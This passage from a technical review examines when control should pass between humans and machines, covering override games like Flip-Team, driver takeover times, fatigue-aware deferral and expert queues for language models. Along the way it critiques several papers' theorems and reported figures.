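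*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) assumes that the agent can always safely do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and at each step it either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance from familiar situations. Beyond a distance of $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of steps (about 14 for a million steps), the agent always abstains. Within that distance, where the possible loss is tolerable, the agent is still optimistic. It divides situations into small groups and follows the policy in each group until the data show that doing so is harmful.

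If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than $T$. Liaw and Plaut also prove that this kind of caution is necessary. When extreme situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent has no situation in which it can learn safely.

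A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop and wait, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't. The car would have to abstain by handing over to a driver, who may not be safe or ready. The independence assumption is another obstacle, because the next situation on the road depends on what the car has just done.

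## When the human can take control unasked

In the models so far, the switching policy determines who acts, and the other agent waits. But a driver who sees the car drifting towards a lorry will grab the wheel, whatever the policy has decided. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) lets the human *override*, which means taking control without being asked. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) develops the model further.

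The model is based on the game in *FlipDyn* (Banik and Bopardikar, 2022), where two opponents repeatedly spend energy to seize control of the same system. The cooperative version keeps the takeovers but gives both players the same costs.

### Four combinations of moves

At each step, the human and the machine each choose to stay idle or to act. Acting costs $h$ for the human and $a$ for the machine. If the machine has control and both act, control always passes to the human. If only the human acts, this override succeeds with probability $p$. If only the machine acts, it keeps control. When the human has control, control passes to the machine only if both act, so the machine can never override the human.

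Let $W_M$ and $W_H$ be the expected future costs with the machine or the human in control after this step's moves. With the machine in control now, the four combinations cost:

| | Machine idle | Machine asks to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | $W_M$ | $W_M + a$ |
| **Human acts** | $pW_H + (1-p)W_M + h$ | $W_H + h + a$ |

The human pays $h$ for an attempt even if it fails. Let $v = W_M - W_H$ be the extra future cost of leaving the machine in control, the same difference that defined the hysteresis band. Subtracting $W_H$ from every entry leaves $v$ and $v+a$ in the top row, and $(1-p)v+h$ and $h+a$ in the bottom row. The top right entry is never the best, because the machine pays $a$ for nothing. Comparing the others gives two thresholds:

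- An override beats leaving the machine in control if $(1-p)v + h < v$, which means $v > h/p$.
- An agreed handover beats an override if $h + a < (1-p)v + h$, which means $v > a/(1-p)$.

If $h/p$ is the smaller threshold, the machine keeps control while $v$ is below $h/p$, the human overrides while $v$ is between $h/p$ and $a/(1-p)$, and both agree to hand over above $a/(1-p)$. With $h = 0.3$, $a = 0.2$ and $p = 0.7$, the thresholds are 0.43 and 0.67. A failed override leaves the machine in control for longer, so the worse the machine is, the more reason there is to accept $a$ in exchange for a certain handover.

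With the human in control, the table is simpler:

| | Machine idle | Machine acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | $W_H$ | $W_H + a$ |
| **Human asks to hand over** | $W_H + h$ | $W_M + h + a$ |

Control should pass to the machine only if $v < -(h+a)$, so the machine must be cheaper by more than both takeover costs together.

Since both agents want the same total to be low, a planner can pick the smallest of the four entries. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that the game is equivalent to an MDP with several agents. However, two agents who choose separately can miss the smallest entry. When the human has control and a handover would help, neither agent can complete it alone, and whoever acts alone adds to the total without achieving anything. Both staying idle is therefore a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither agent can improve by changing only its own move, even though acting together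 would give a lower total. *Flip Co-op* calls its equilibrium unique, which overlooks this one. A real car would need a signal, such as a chime, to tell the driver that it is ready.

### How reliable an override has to be

The override range exists only if $h/p \le a/(1-p)$. Multiplying out gives $h(1-p) \le ap$, and therefore

$$p \ge \frac{h}{h+a}.$$

A human who keeps trying until an override works needs, on average, $1/p$ attempts at a total cost of $h/p$. An agreed handover costs $h+a$. Overriding therefore has the lower average cost only if $h/p < h+a$, which is the same condition as above.

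For $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, the minimum is 0.6:

| $p$ | Machine keeps control | Human overrides | Both agree to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $v$ up to 0.5 | never | $v$ above 0.5 |
| 0.7 | $v$ up to 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.67 | $v$ above 0.67 |
| 0.9 | $v$ up to 0.33 | 0.33 to 2 | $v$ above 2 |

The first row differs from the published theorem. Below the minimum, according to the table of costs, the machine should keep control up to $v = h+a$. The theorem puts this limit at $a/(1-p)$, which is 0.29 when $p = 0.3$. Following the theorem at $v = 0.4$ therefore leads to a handover that costs 0.5 to save 0.4.

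The mistake seems to have affected the numerical results too. In one example in *Flip-Team*, the minimum is 0.636. Any two values of $p$ below that should lead to the same policy, because nobody uses the override, but the policies plotted for 0.4 and 0.55 differ. The same example shows that passing the minimum isn't enough to make overrides useful, since $v$ also has to fall inside the range. Overrides first appear at a $p$ of about 0.68, and at 0.9 they are the best choice in 32 of the 40 steps.

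The right to override saves little in this model. The saving at any one step peaks at $p(h+a)-h$, when $v = h+a$. This maximum is 0.05 for $p = 0.7$ and can never exceed $a$. The machine always agrees to hand over when a handover is worthwhile, so an override only saves the cost of its agreement. In a real car, an override matters most when the machine hasn't detected that it is failing. That can't happen in this model, because the machine's information about $v$ is as good as the human's.

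### Two meanings of $p$

*Flip-Team* defines $p$ as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, since a slow interface or the system's own rules might block it. Banik and Hovakimyan describe $p$ differently in their other 2026 paper, which tests the model on a quadrotor. There, $p$ is the human's inclination to override, which is high for an alert operator and low for a tired or trusting one. Both papers use the same equations.

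They suit only the first meaning. A driver who pulls at the wheel makes the effort whether or not the car responds, so charging $h$ for every attempt is reasonable. But a driver who isn't inclined to intervene makes no effort, so $h$ should not be charged. The expected takeover cost is then $ph$, and the entry for an override becomes $(1-p)v + ph$. This is below $v$ whenever $v > h$, and it beats an agreed handover until $v$ reaches $h + a/(1-p)$. The override range therefore always exists, and $p$ no longer has to exceed $h/(h+a)$.

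This matters because the quadrotor paper bases advice for designers on the minimum. If $p$ is too low, designers should alert the human or make taking over easier. If $p$ is consistently high, the human may be intervening too much, and designers might try to build the human's trust in the machine. But in the model, a higher $p$ never raises the cost of the best policy, so the second piece of advice needs a justification from outside the model.

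An override requires both a willing person and a working control. *SecODD* (2026), which covers automated cyber defence, defines the probability of intervention as the chance that a qualified override arrives within a time limit. It estimates this from records of acknowledged alerts, the availability of the override channel and confirmation that staff are on call. If a driver reacts in time 80% of the time and the car responds to 95% of attempts, the combined probability is 0.76.

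*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) models drone navigation and adds a separate probability that the supervisor hands control back. This probability can depend on how long the override has lasted. In Flip-Team, the human hands control back as soon as the plan calls for it.

### When the human and the machine have different goals

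*Flip Co-op* offers a third interpretation, that $p$ is below 1 because the human and the machine have different goals. Its alternative version sets $p$ to 1 and gives each agent its own costs. Banik and Hovakimyan keep this problem manageable by turning it into a *potential game*, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's cost whenever only that agent changes its move. A planner can then work with that function instead of two conflicting cost functions.

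When the human has control, this function exists only if both agents assign the same value to $v$. They may disagree about the cost of a takeover, but not about how much worse the machine would be at the task. This condition fails, for example, when a nervous passenger expects an autopilot to perform worse than the autopilot itself predicts.

### The linear-quadratic case

Filling in a cost table for every state is impractical when the state is continuous, like a drone's altitude. Banik and Hovakimyan therefore derive formulas for *linear-quadratic* systems, in which the next state is a linear function of the current one and all costs are quadratic.

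In the one-dimensional example from *Flip-Team*, $x$ is the distance from a target. The human reduces $x$ by 9% per step and the machine reduces it by 6%. Each step costs $1.2x^2$ with the human in control and $1.0x^2$ with the machine. A takeover costs the human $0.35x^2$ and the machine $0.2x^2$. The future costs are also multiples of $x^2$, which can be written as $P_H x^2$ and $P_M x^2$, so

$$v = \left(0.94^2 P_M - 0.91^2 P_H\right)x^2.$$

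Every term in the comparison contains $x^2$, which cancels, so the best choice depends only on the number of steps left, and a planner can work out the whole schedule in advance. If the final state has the same cost weights as the others, $v/x^2$ is −0.11 with one step left, 0.06 with six and 0.59 with eleven. The machine is better over a short period because each of its steps has a lower cost, but over a longer period the human's faster corrections outweigh that advantage. An agreed handover adds $0.55x^2$ to the total cost, so if overrides are too unreliable to use, the machine should hand over only when at least eleven steps remain.

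A schedule like this does not depend on how badly things are going. A drone ten metres off course and one ten centimetres off course switch control at the same moment, because the takeover costs grow in proportion to the other costs.

With more than one dimension, the numbers $P_H$ and $P_M$ become matrices, and $v$ can be large for some kinds of error and small for others. A car might need its human driver when it is off-centre but not when it is pointing slightly the wrong way. The published recursion makes one choice for all states at each step, and chooses an agreed handover if the matrices have no clear order, so it may miss the best policy. (In *Flip Co-op*, some signs in the linear-quadratic formulas also contradict its cost table. The 2026 papers correct them.)

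*Flip-Team* includes a two-dimensional test in which a car has to stay in its lane. The highest possible cost from a starting error of length 1 is 270.2 for the machine alone, 222.5 for the human alone and 219.8 for the switching rule when the machine starts. The gain over the human alone is about 1%, and none of it should come from overrides, because the test sets $p$ to 0.6, below the minimum of 0.667 for its costs.

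### The quadrotor test

In the second 2026 paper, a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, has to descend to a target altitude in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The state is its altitude and vertical speed. The "human" is a controller that reaches the target quickly at a high cost, and the machine reaches it more slowly at a lower cost. The takeover costs are $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.2$, multiplied by the squared size of the error, so the minimum useful $p$ is 0.6. The human's $p$ is 0.3 for the first 9 steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last 8.

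Banik and Hovakimyan compared four strategies over 1,000 simulated runs with random starting states. The threshold rule gives control to the human when the error is above 1 and returns it when the error falls below 1.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human alone | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Error threshold | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
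| Flip-Team rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The Flip-Team rule has a 6% lower cost than the human alone and an 11% lower cost than the machine alone. The reductions in the paper's conclusion are 35% and 47%, which contradict the table.

The threshold rule, which hands control to the better controller when the error is large, cost 28% more than leaving the human in charge and 21% more than leaving the machine in charge. Switching badly can therefore be worse than not switching, even when a team could gain from switching well. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the result to unnecessary transitions, but the threshold rule switched only half as often as their own rule. Bad timing is a likelier explanation, since takeovers cost most when the error is large. Failed overrides may also have contributed, because each one adds $h$ to the cost without counting as a switch. Banik and Hovakimyan tested only one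 threshold, so a better-tuned one might have done much better.

The winning rule also conflicts with the paper's own theorem, under which no override is worthwhile when $p$ is below 0.6. According to the paper, if the machine has control early on, the human keeps trying to override while the machine stays idle, even though $p$ is only 0.3 in the first nine steps. At a fixed error size, an average of 3.3 attempts would cost 1.0, twice the cost of an agreed handover. The true best policy may therefore cost less than 40.5.

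Once the human has control, the rule is in effect a schedule that returns control to the machine near step 21. A fixed handover at that step would have been a stronger baseline than the threshold rule.

### Taking over after recent errors

A supervisor may still have reason to consider errors, even though the threshold rule fails. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies AI coding agents, whose mistakes tend to cluster. In one recorded session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place and later wrongly reported that some setup code was missing. Across two collections of agent records, a model that included recent errors predicted later errors better than a model that didn't.

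Takeovers are uncertain here too, but the supervisor controls the uncertainty by choosing a *rate* of switching. Higher rates carry a larger penalty. At a rate of 2 per hour, the average wait is half an hour, and the chance of a takeover within that time is 63%. In one simulated run, a learned policy raised the rate of takeover after errors occurred under AI control, and raised the rate of handing back when the human had control and no errors occurred. Averaged over 4,096 runs from each start, the policy scored −93.6 when the AI started, against −98.1 for the AI alone (higher is better). When the human started, it scored −94.7, against −96.0 for the human alone.

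When the AI started in control, the human was in control 0.9% of the time if errors were half as likely as in the baseline to trigger more errors, and 74% of the time if they were 1.5 times as likely. Yan and colleagues leave immediate emergency overrides out of the model, so it suits decisions about who should run a project for the next hour better than situations like a driver grabbing the wheel.

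### Estimating $p$ from past interventions

Flip-Team assumes that the planner knows the costs, the dynamics and $p$. In a demonstration, Banik and Hovakimyan's *Shared Autonomy* replaces the known costs and dynamics with neural networks that learn future costs from data, and reports that early results are better than leaving either agent in control. It gives no regret bound.

For $p$, the quadrotor paper proposes a simple proportion. At each step of the task, the system counts the past episodes in which the machine had control and did not ask to hand over. The estimate is the share of those episodes in which the human chose to override. If there were 80 and the human overrode in 24, the estimate is 0.3. To follow changes within an episode, the system can instead update a running average:

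$$\hat{p}_k = \lambda\,\hat{p}_{k-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{override at step } k\}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, an estimate of 0.3 rises to 0.37 after an override and falls to 0.27 after a step without one.

Neither formula estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds, which would require dividing successes by attempts. They also don't cleanly measure people's inclination to override, because people refrain when nothing is wrong. If the machine drives very well, even a vigilant driver would rarely override it, so the estimate would be near zero and the system would alert the driver.

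Data from real users show that a raw rate can be misleading. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. But new users more often approved each action in advance, so they had less need to interrupt. Only some interruptions were corrections. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of them, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. With the 9% rate as the estimate, overriding would look worthwhile only if the machine's takeover cost were about ten times the human's.

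The probability also varies between people. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using an AI agent on 400 web tasks. Some hardly ever intervened, some stepped in briefly and then returned control, and others took over late and finished the task themselves. A single $p$ would fit few of them, and Flip-Team cannot represent a person who won't hand control back.

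Guo and colleagues trained models to predict interventions from the current page, the agent's proposed action and the steps so far. This is close to the state-dependent estimate of $p$ that Banik and Hovakimyan leave for future work. The best model was right at 85.3% of steps, the same as always predicting no intervention, though it did catch some interventions (its F1 score was 0.30, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms). Even so, users rated an agent that used such predictions to decide when to consult them 37% higher than an earlier version, although only 16 people rated it and 12 of them had never used the earlier one.

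## When the human's performance depends on switching, fatigue or workload

UCRL2-MC assumes that, in the same situation, a driver who has just looked up from a phone acts like one who has been driving for an hour. *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* acknowledges that people often violate this assumption.

The resulting error does not average out. In the truck example, slowing down leads to an expected total cost of 2 and keeping speed to 5. Suppose a human driver slows down nine times out of ten, but only half the time in the first step after taking over. If one in twenty of the human's recorded steps in that state followed a handover, the estimated probability of slowing down is 0.88. The learner therefore estimates a cost of 2.36 after a handover, when the true expected cost is 3.5. A machine that slows down six times out of ten has an expected cost of 3.2, so if a switch costs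 less than 0.84, the learner hands over to the human and makes the outcome worse. As handovers in that state become more common, the estimated probability falls, and the learner then underestimates how often a human who is already driving slows down.

### Letting the human's habits depend on who drove last

The simplest fix, suggested by Balazadeh and colleagues, is to keep separate confidence sets for agents who have just taken over. The probability $p_{d'}(a \mid s)$ becomes $p_{d'}(a \mid s, d)$, where $d$ is the agent who acted at the previous step. The human then has one policy for the first step after a takeover and another for every later step, and the regret proof still works.

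The switching rule changes slightly. The cost of giving control to $d'$, leaving out the switching cost, now depends on who had it before, so it becomes $W_t(s,d',d)$. A machine that has control should hand over when

$$W_t(s,M,M) - W_t(s,H,M) > c_x(H,M).$$

A poor first step effectively raises the switching cost by $W_t(s,H,M) - W_t(s,H,H)$, which is $3.5 - 2.3 = 1.2$ in the truck example. On an empty road this difference might be close to zero, so the hysteresis band can be wider at a junction than on a quiet motorway even though $c_x$ is the same in both places.

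In theory, this requires little extra data. The number of agents' distributions rises from $|S||D|$ to $|S||D|^2$, which multiplies the agents' term in the regret bound by $\sqrt{|D|}$. For the lane-driving task, that term grows from about $1{,}060\sqrt{T}$ to $1{,}500\sqrt{T}$. The whole bound grows by only 1.3%, because most of it comes from learning about the road. That part does not change, since the effect of braking does not depend on when the driver took over.

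The new policies take longer to learn than this suggests, because the first step after a handover is rare. Suppose that in the earlier task, with 100 states and 20 steps per episode, the human takes over once per episode, equally often in every state. The algorithm then needs about 4,700 episodes before its confidence sets for drivers who have just taken over exclude anything. Until then it plans as if takeovers could go perfectly, so it has to try many bad ones before it learns to avoid them.

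The repair also covers only one step. If a step lasts one second and a driver needs ten seconds to settle, the model treats the driver as fully settled after one second. A designer could make the human's policy depend on the time since the takeover, but this would require another set of distributions for each second.

### What a takeover costs a driver

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no single takeover time that suits all situations. In one collection of 520 cases from the literature, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases that four manufacturers reported, the average was 1.14 seconds.

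Sekadakis and Yannis's meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that alerts were associated with 64.7% shorter takeover times and head-up displays with 14.8% shorter times, while each extra lane was associated with 14.2% longer times. Shorter takeover times were also associated with harsher acceleration and braking, more weaving within the lane and moderately more crashes. Setting $c_x$ in proportion to takeover time would therefore give the lowest values to some of the most dangerous takeovers.

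Studies conflict on how urgency affects takeover time. Sekadakis and Yannis associate urgent requests with takeover times 36.7% longer, but *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, an older meta-analysis of 129 studies, found shorter times in more urgent situations, and Liang and colleagues report the same general pattern. A planner should not rely on either result without measurements from its own car.

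The older analysis also found that drivers take substantially longer to take over after using a handheld device. To account for this, a designer would have to add the driver's activity to the state. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies such activities by their visual, auditory, motor and mental demands. These demands could serve as four extra state variables.

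Drivers take time to return to normal after they start steering. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) reports two simulator experiments in which speed and steering took eight to ten seconds to stabilise, and heart rate and skin conductance took longer.

These measurements suggest a way to set $c_x$. A designer could estimate how much higher the environment cost is in the ten seconds after a takeover than in settled driving under the same conditions, then add an amount for the driver's effort. If the environment cost is 0.3 per second higher after a takeover, the total is 3 per takeover before effort, which is 30 times the switching cost in the lane-driving simulation. If the human's policy already depends on who drove last, the model includes the human's poor first step after a takeover, so $c_x$ should exclude that step to avoid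 counting the same risk twice.

This calculation should use the distribution of takeover times rather than the mean, because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. Suppose 95% of takeovers take 2 seconds and 5% take 16, and the machine can cope for another 8 seconds. The mean takeover time is only 2.7 seconds, but one handover in twenty fails. If a failure carries a penalty of 10, this adds 0.5 to the expected penalty of each handover.

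The switching model also transfers control within a single step. If each step lasts one second, a real car has to request a takeover several steps ahead and keep driving in the meantime. Liang and colleagues find that outcomes improve when drivers get more time than they need but worsen when they get far too much, partly because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. Many real takeovers happen without a request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) studies drivers who intervene on their own initiative and measures the time between their first action and the system's disengagement.

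### Training the machine together with the switching rule

If people drive worse just after a handover, one response is to improve the switching rule. Another, which Straitouri and colleagues choose, is to change the machine so that it needs fewer handovers at bad moments.

The method uses two neural networks. The *critic* estimates the expected future cost of giving control to each agent, and the switching rule picks the agent with the lower estimated cost, except for occasional random choices for exploration. The *actor* is the machine's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training has an offline stage, which uses recordings of the human driving alone, and a live stage, in which the human and the machine share control.

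The offline stage is safe because the machine never touches the wheel, but the recordings show only what the human did. The method corrects for this with *importance weights*. If the human brakes 20% of the time in some state and the current machine policy would brake 60% of the time, each recorded braking counts three times. After each recorded step, the parameters change according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_t\, E_t\, r_t\, \delta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_{M,\theta}(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{M,\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

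The gradient points towards parameters that make the recorded action more likely. The factor $\delta_t = c_e(s_t,a_t) + v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$ is the amount by which the step's outcome exceeded the critic's estimate of future cost, $v$. If $\delta_t$ is positive, the update makes the machine less likely to take that action. The learning rate $\alpha_t$ sets the size of the change, and $r_t$ is the importance weight.

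The remaining factor, $E_t$, corrects for the difference between the states a shared drive would reach and those a human-only drive would reach. The paper calculates it step by step as $E_t = m_t + \varrho_{t-1}E_{t-1}$. Here $m_t$ is 1 if the switching rule would give the machine control and 0 otherwise, and $\varrho_{t-1}$ is the previous step's importance weight, or 1 if the human would have had control at that step.

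This formula does not follow from the paper's derivation, because the theorem has two matrices in the wrong order. The derivation gives zero weight to any step the human would control, since the machine's policy has no effect there. The published formula can still give such a step weight if the machine had control before it. For a two-step drive with the human first and the machine second, the published formula gives the machine's step a weight of 1, while the derivation gives it 2. The live stage does not use $E_t$, so it may correct some of the resulting error.

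Importance weights also fail if the human never does something that the machine might do. If a driver never overtakes, the recordings contain no overtaking to reweight. The theory therefore assumes that the human has some chance of taking every action the machine might take. It also assumes that the human's action probabilities are known exactly, and the experiments used the true probabilities.

In the live stage, the machine learns only from steps where it has control. The critic learns from data that include how the human behaves when control switches, which the offline recordings cannot capture.

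Straitouri and colleagues prove that the critic converges if the switching rule is fixed, but in their method the rule depends on the critic and changes with it. They say a convergence proof for the complete method could be a "breakthrough", and they give no regret bound. However, neural networks can handle far more states than UCRL2-MC's tables.

The experiments tested the method on a longer version of the lane-driving task, with 20 steps per episode and a view of the next six rows. The simulated human looks only one step ahead and mistakes one kind of obstacle for clear road. The three scenarios differ in what each driver overlooks and in the control costs.

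| Scenario | Human overlooks | Machine overlooks | Control cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary blind spots | Cars | Grass | None |
| Human prefers to keep control | Cars | Nothing | 1 for the machine |
| Human inattentive after switching | Grass always, cars at the moment of switching | Stones | 1 for the human |

When the human and machine had complementary blind spots, the trained pair had a lower average cost than either driver alone, and the machine drove about 45% of the time. When the human preferred to keep control, the machine drove only about 25% of the time, mostly to avoid dangerous situations. The pair again did better than either driver alone, but the machine alone was a weak baseline here because its control cost of 1 per step added up to 20 per episode, as much as hitting two cars.

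The most important comparison is with a fixed machine, which had already learned to drive alone, so that only its switching rule could still learn. The fixed and trainable machines did about equally well in the first two scenarios. The trainable one had a clear advantage only when the human was inattentive after switching. In one example, the fixed machine was approaching a stone it could not recognise, so the rule gave control to the human, who then failed to notice a car. In the same place, the method with the trainable machine kept it in control.

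That advantage may not require retraining the machine. The switching rule in these experiments depends on the state of the road but not on who was last in control, so it treats handing control to the human the same as leaving the human in control. Because the human lapses only after a switch, the rule can learn only the average effect of the lapse. If the state included the last agent, as in the model of Balazadeh and colleagues, a rule for the fixed machine could learn to bring the human in one step earlier, before any car is near. The experiment does not include such a rule.

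Each method ran only once per scenario, so small differences could be due to chance. The live stage for the inattentive human took 200,000 episodes, which would take a commuter who drove twice a day 274 years.

### Fatigue as part of the state

A driver can also get worse gradually over hours of work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of decline for image classification. Its system, FALCON, decides for each image in a session whether the AI or a human should classify it. The state is the image and $n$, the number of images the human has already classified in that session. Each deferral to the human raises $n$ by 1.

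The human's accuracy follows a curve with a warm-up and a decline:

$$f(n) = \begin{cases} f_0 + (f_{\text{peak}} - f_0)\left(\dfrac{n}{n_{\text{peak}}}\right)^2 & \text{if } n \le n_{\text{peak}}, \\[2ex] f_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{f_{\text{peak}} - f_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(n - n_{\text{mid}})}} & \text{if } n > n_{\text{peak}}. \end{cases}$$

With one of the paper's parameter sets and a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 5 images, then falls to 85% after about 38 and 73% after 60.

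When the human tires, deferring an image to them lowers their accuracy on later ones. Suppose an easy image comes first and a hard one second. The AI is right 90% of the time on the easy image and 50% on the hard one. The human is right 95% of the time on the first image they see and 80% on the next. A rule that considers one image at a time gives both to the human and gets an average of 1.75 right. Leaving the easy one to the AI raises the average to 1.85, because the human is still fresh for the hard one.

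With FALCON, the designer chooses a range for the human's share of the work, such as 55% to 65%, instead of a fixed control cost. During training, a penalty on human decisions rises while the share is above that range, and a second penalty discourages using the human too little. The effect resembles adjusting $c_c(H)$ until the share falls within the range, and the range may be easier to specify than a cost per decision.

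Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant human accuracy, on four image collections. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the AI's share of the work, so it is roughly the average accuracy over all ways of dividing the work. FALCON beat the best rival by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of everyday images, they also varied how fast the human tires and trained every method on the relevant pattern:

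| Human performance | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | 79.6 | 78.8 |
| Normal fatigue | 76.9 | 73.1 |
| Rapid fatigue | 72.4 | 67.4 |

The lead grew from 0.8 to 5.0 points as fatigue worsened, which is consistent with the gain coming from tracking fatigue. Dividing the work also beat both the human alone and the AI alone under normal and rapid fatigue, but not when the human's performance stayed high.

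All the humans in these tests are simulated. The closest link to real people is a published record of radiologists whose rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. The researchers applied that decline to simulated experts classifying images of colon tissue, and FALCON again did best. The researchers did not test whether real experts tire the same way when an algorithm chooses their cases.

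Two assumptions make the model a poor fit for driving. First, it assumes the human does not recover within a session, so ten decisions in a row are as tiring as ten with long rests in between. Second, it assumes only the human's own decisions are tiring, but Liang and colleagues list prolonged passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue in automated cars, so a driver who has to watch the machine may also get tired. A more realistic workload variable would rise or fall while the machine drives, depending on what the human is doing.

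Adding workload to UCRL2-MC would increase the regret bound by only a little if just the human's confidence sets depended on it. This is possible because fatigue changes the driver's actions but not how the environment responds to them. In the ten-step lane-driving task, the agents' term would rise from about $1{,}060\sqrt{T}$ to $2{,}490\sqrt{T}$, and the whole bound by about 4%. Simply making workload part of the state would instead multiply both the number of states and the environment's term by ten. Separating the agents from the environment is therefore useful even for a single team.

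### Deferring to experts with a queue

Experts can be unavailable even when they are not tired. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the queries that a language model passes to human experts wait in a queue, and the experts always answer correctly, however long the queue is. Each query has a fixed cost $c_{\text{exp}}$ for the expert's work and a holding cost $c_{\text{hold}}$ for every round it waits. A wrong answer from the model has a cost $c_{\text{err}}$.

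Every answer comes with a confidence level $j$, such as how often the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The probability that an answer at level $j$ is correct, $h_j$, is unknown at the start. If a planner knew it, the best rule at round $t$ with $b$ queries waiting would be to defer when

$$h_j < 1 - \frac{\kappa_t(b)}{c_{\text{err}}},$$

where $\kappa_t(b)$ is the full price of one more deferral. It consists of $c_{\text{exp}}$ plus the expected increase in all later costs from having another query in the queue. Those later costs include both the waiting time and the chance that the queue will be too long when a harder query arrives.

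The paper's main experiments assign penalties of 1 for an error, 0.25 for an expert's work and 0.03 per round of waiting, and the experts finish a query in 35% of rounds. In the last round, with an empty queue, the penalty for deferring is 0.31, so the rule defers queries that the model has less than a 69% chance of answering correctly. With four queries waiting, the penalty rises to 0.65 and the threshold drops to 35%. A model that is right half the time should then answer the query itself, even though an expert would certainly do better.

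A planner that accounts for fatigue also needs a larger state, but it adds the human's workload instead of the queue. For a radiologist who is tired and behind schedule, the state would need to include both the workload and the queue.

Learning $h_j$ is difficult because the system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only after it defers the query and an expert deals with it. A learner that relied on plain averages could overestimate the accuracy at a confidence level after a few lucky answers, stop deferring at that level and never collect the data needed to correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm, KL-PBD, instead plans with the lowest accuracy that the data plausibly allow. This pessimism about the model and UCRL2-MC's optimism about an unfamiliar driver both favour the choice that produces information.

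Suppose the model has been right in 45 of 50 reviewed cases at some level. In a run of 100,000 queries, KL-PBD would treat its accuracy as 56%. With the two thresholds above, it would keep deferring while the queue is empty but accept the model's answer when four queries are waiting. If the model stayed 90% accurate, KL-PBD would accept its answers even with an empty queue after about 115 reviews in total.

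With $K$ confidence levels and $T$ rounds, KL-PBD's worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. If every accuracy that differs from a threshold does so by at least $\gamma$, regret grows only as $K\log T/\gamma$. The paper's lower bounds show that these rates are nearly optimal. KL-PBD has far less to learn than UCRL2-MC, because the main analysis assumes the arrival and service probabilities are known, leaving only the $K$ accuracies to estimate. Deferring a query also doesn't affect which queries arrive later, whereas a driver's action changes the road ahead.

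The experiments used two Qwen language models on two collections of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, MedMCQA. Each model answered every question 20 times, which gave 21 confidence levels. The experiments simulated the experts from the known answers. Over 100,000 queries, a variant of KL-PBD with narrower confidence bounds had the lowest regret in all six combinations of model and collection, as little as a quarter of the original KL-PBD's.

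A rule that treated the model's agreement with itself as its true accuracy did well on mathematics, where the two were closely related. On the medical questions, the rule's regret was 20 to 65 times that of the best variant. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could finish each query before the next arrived. With slower experts, KL-PBD generally had much lower regret than algorithms that ignored the queue.

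## Other ways to learn the switching rule

UCRL2-MC learns about each state separately, which works only if there are few states. The lane-driving simulation has only 1,875 states because the car sees one row ahead. Each additional row has three cells, with four possible types per cell, so it multiplies the number of states by 64. A car that could see six rows ahead would have about two trillion states. Visiting each of them once, at one step per second, would take more than 60,000 years.

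Most of those states differ only in details, such as a patch of grass six rows away. A driver who brakes for a lorry when the grass is there will almost certainly brake when it isn't, but a table of counts treats the two cases as unrelated. The methods below can apply experience from one situation to similar ones, or learn from existing data, but none has a regret bound.

The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) counts nine works that learn when or how to intervene and six that rely on rules or thresholds. Rules are easy to inspect but fail when conditions change. Learned policies adapt to the person, but hardly any of the work reviewed addresses what such a policy should be allowed to do, and to whom.

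### A manager that watches the team

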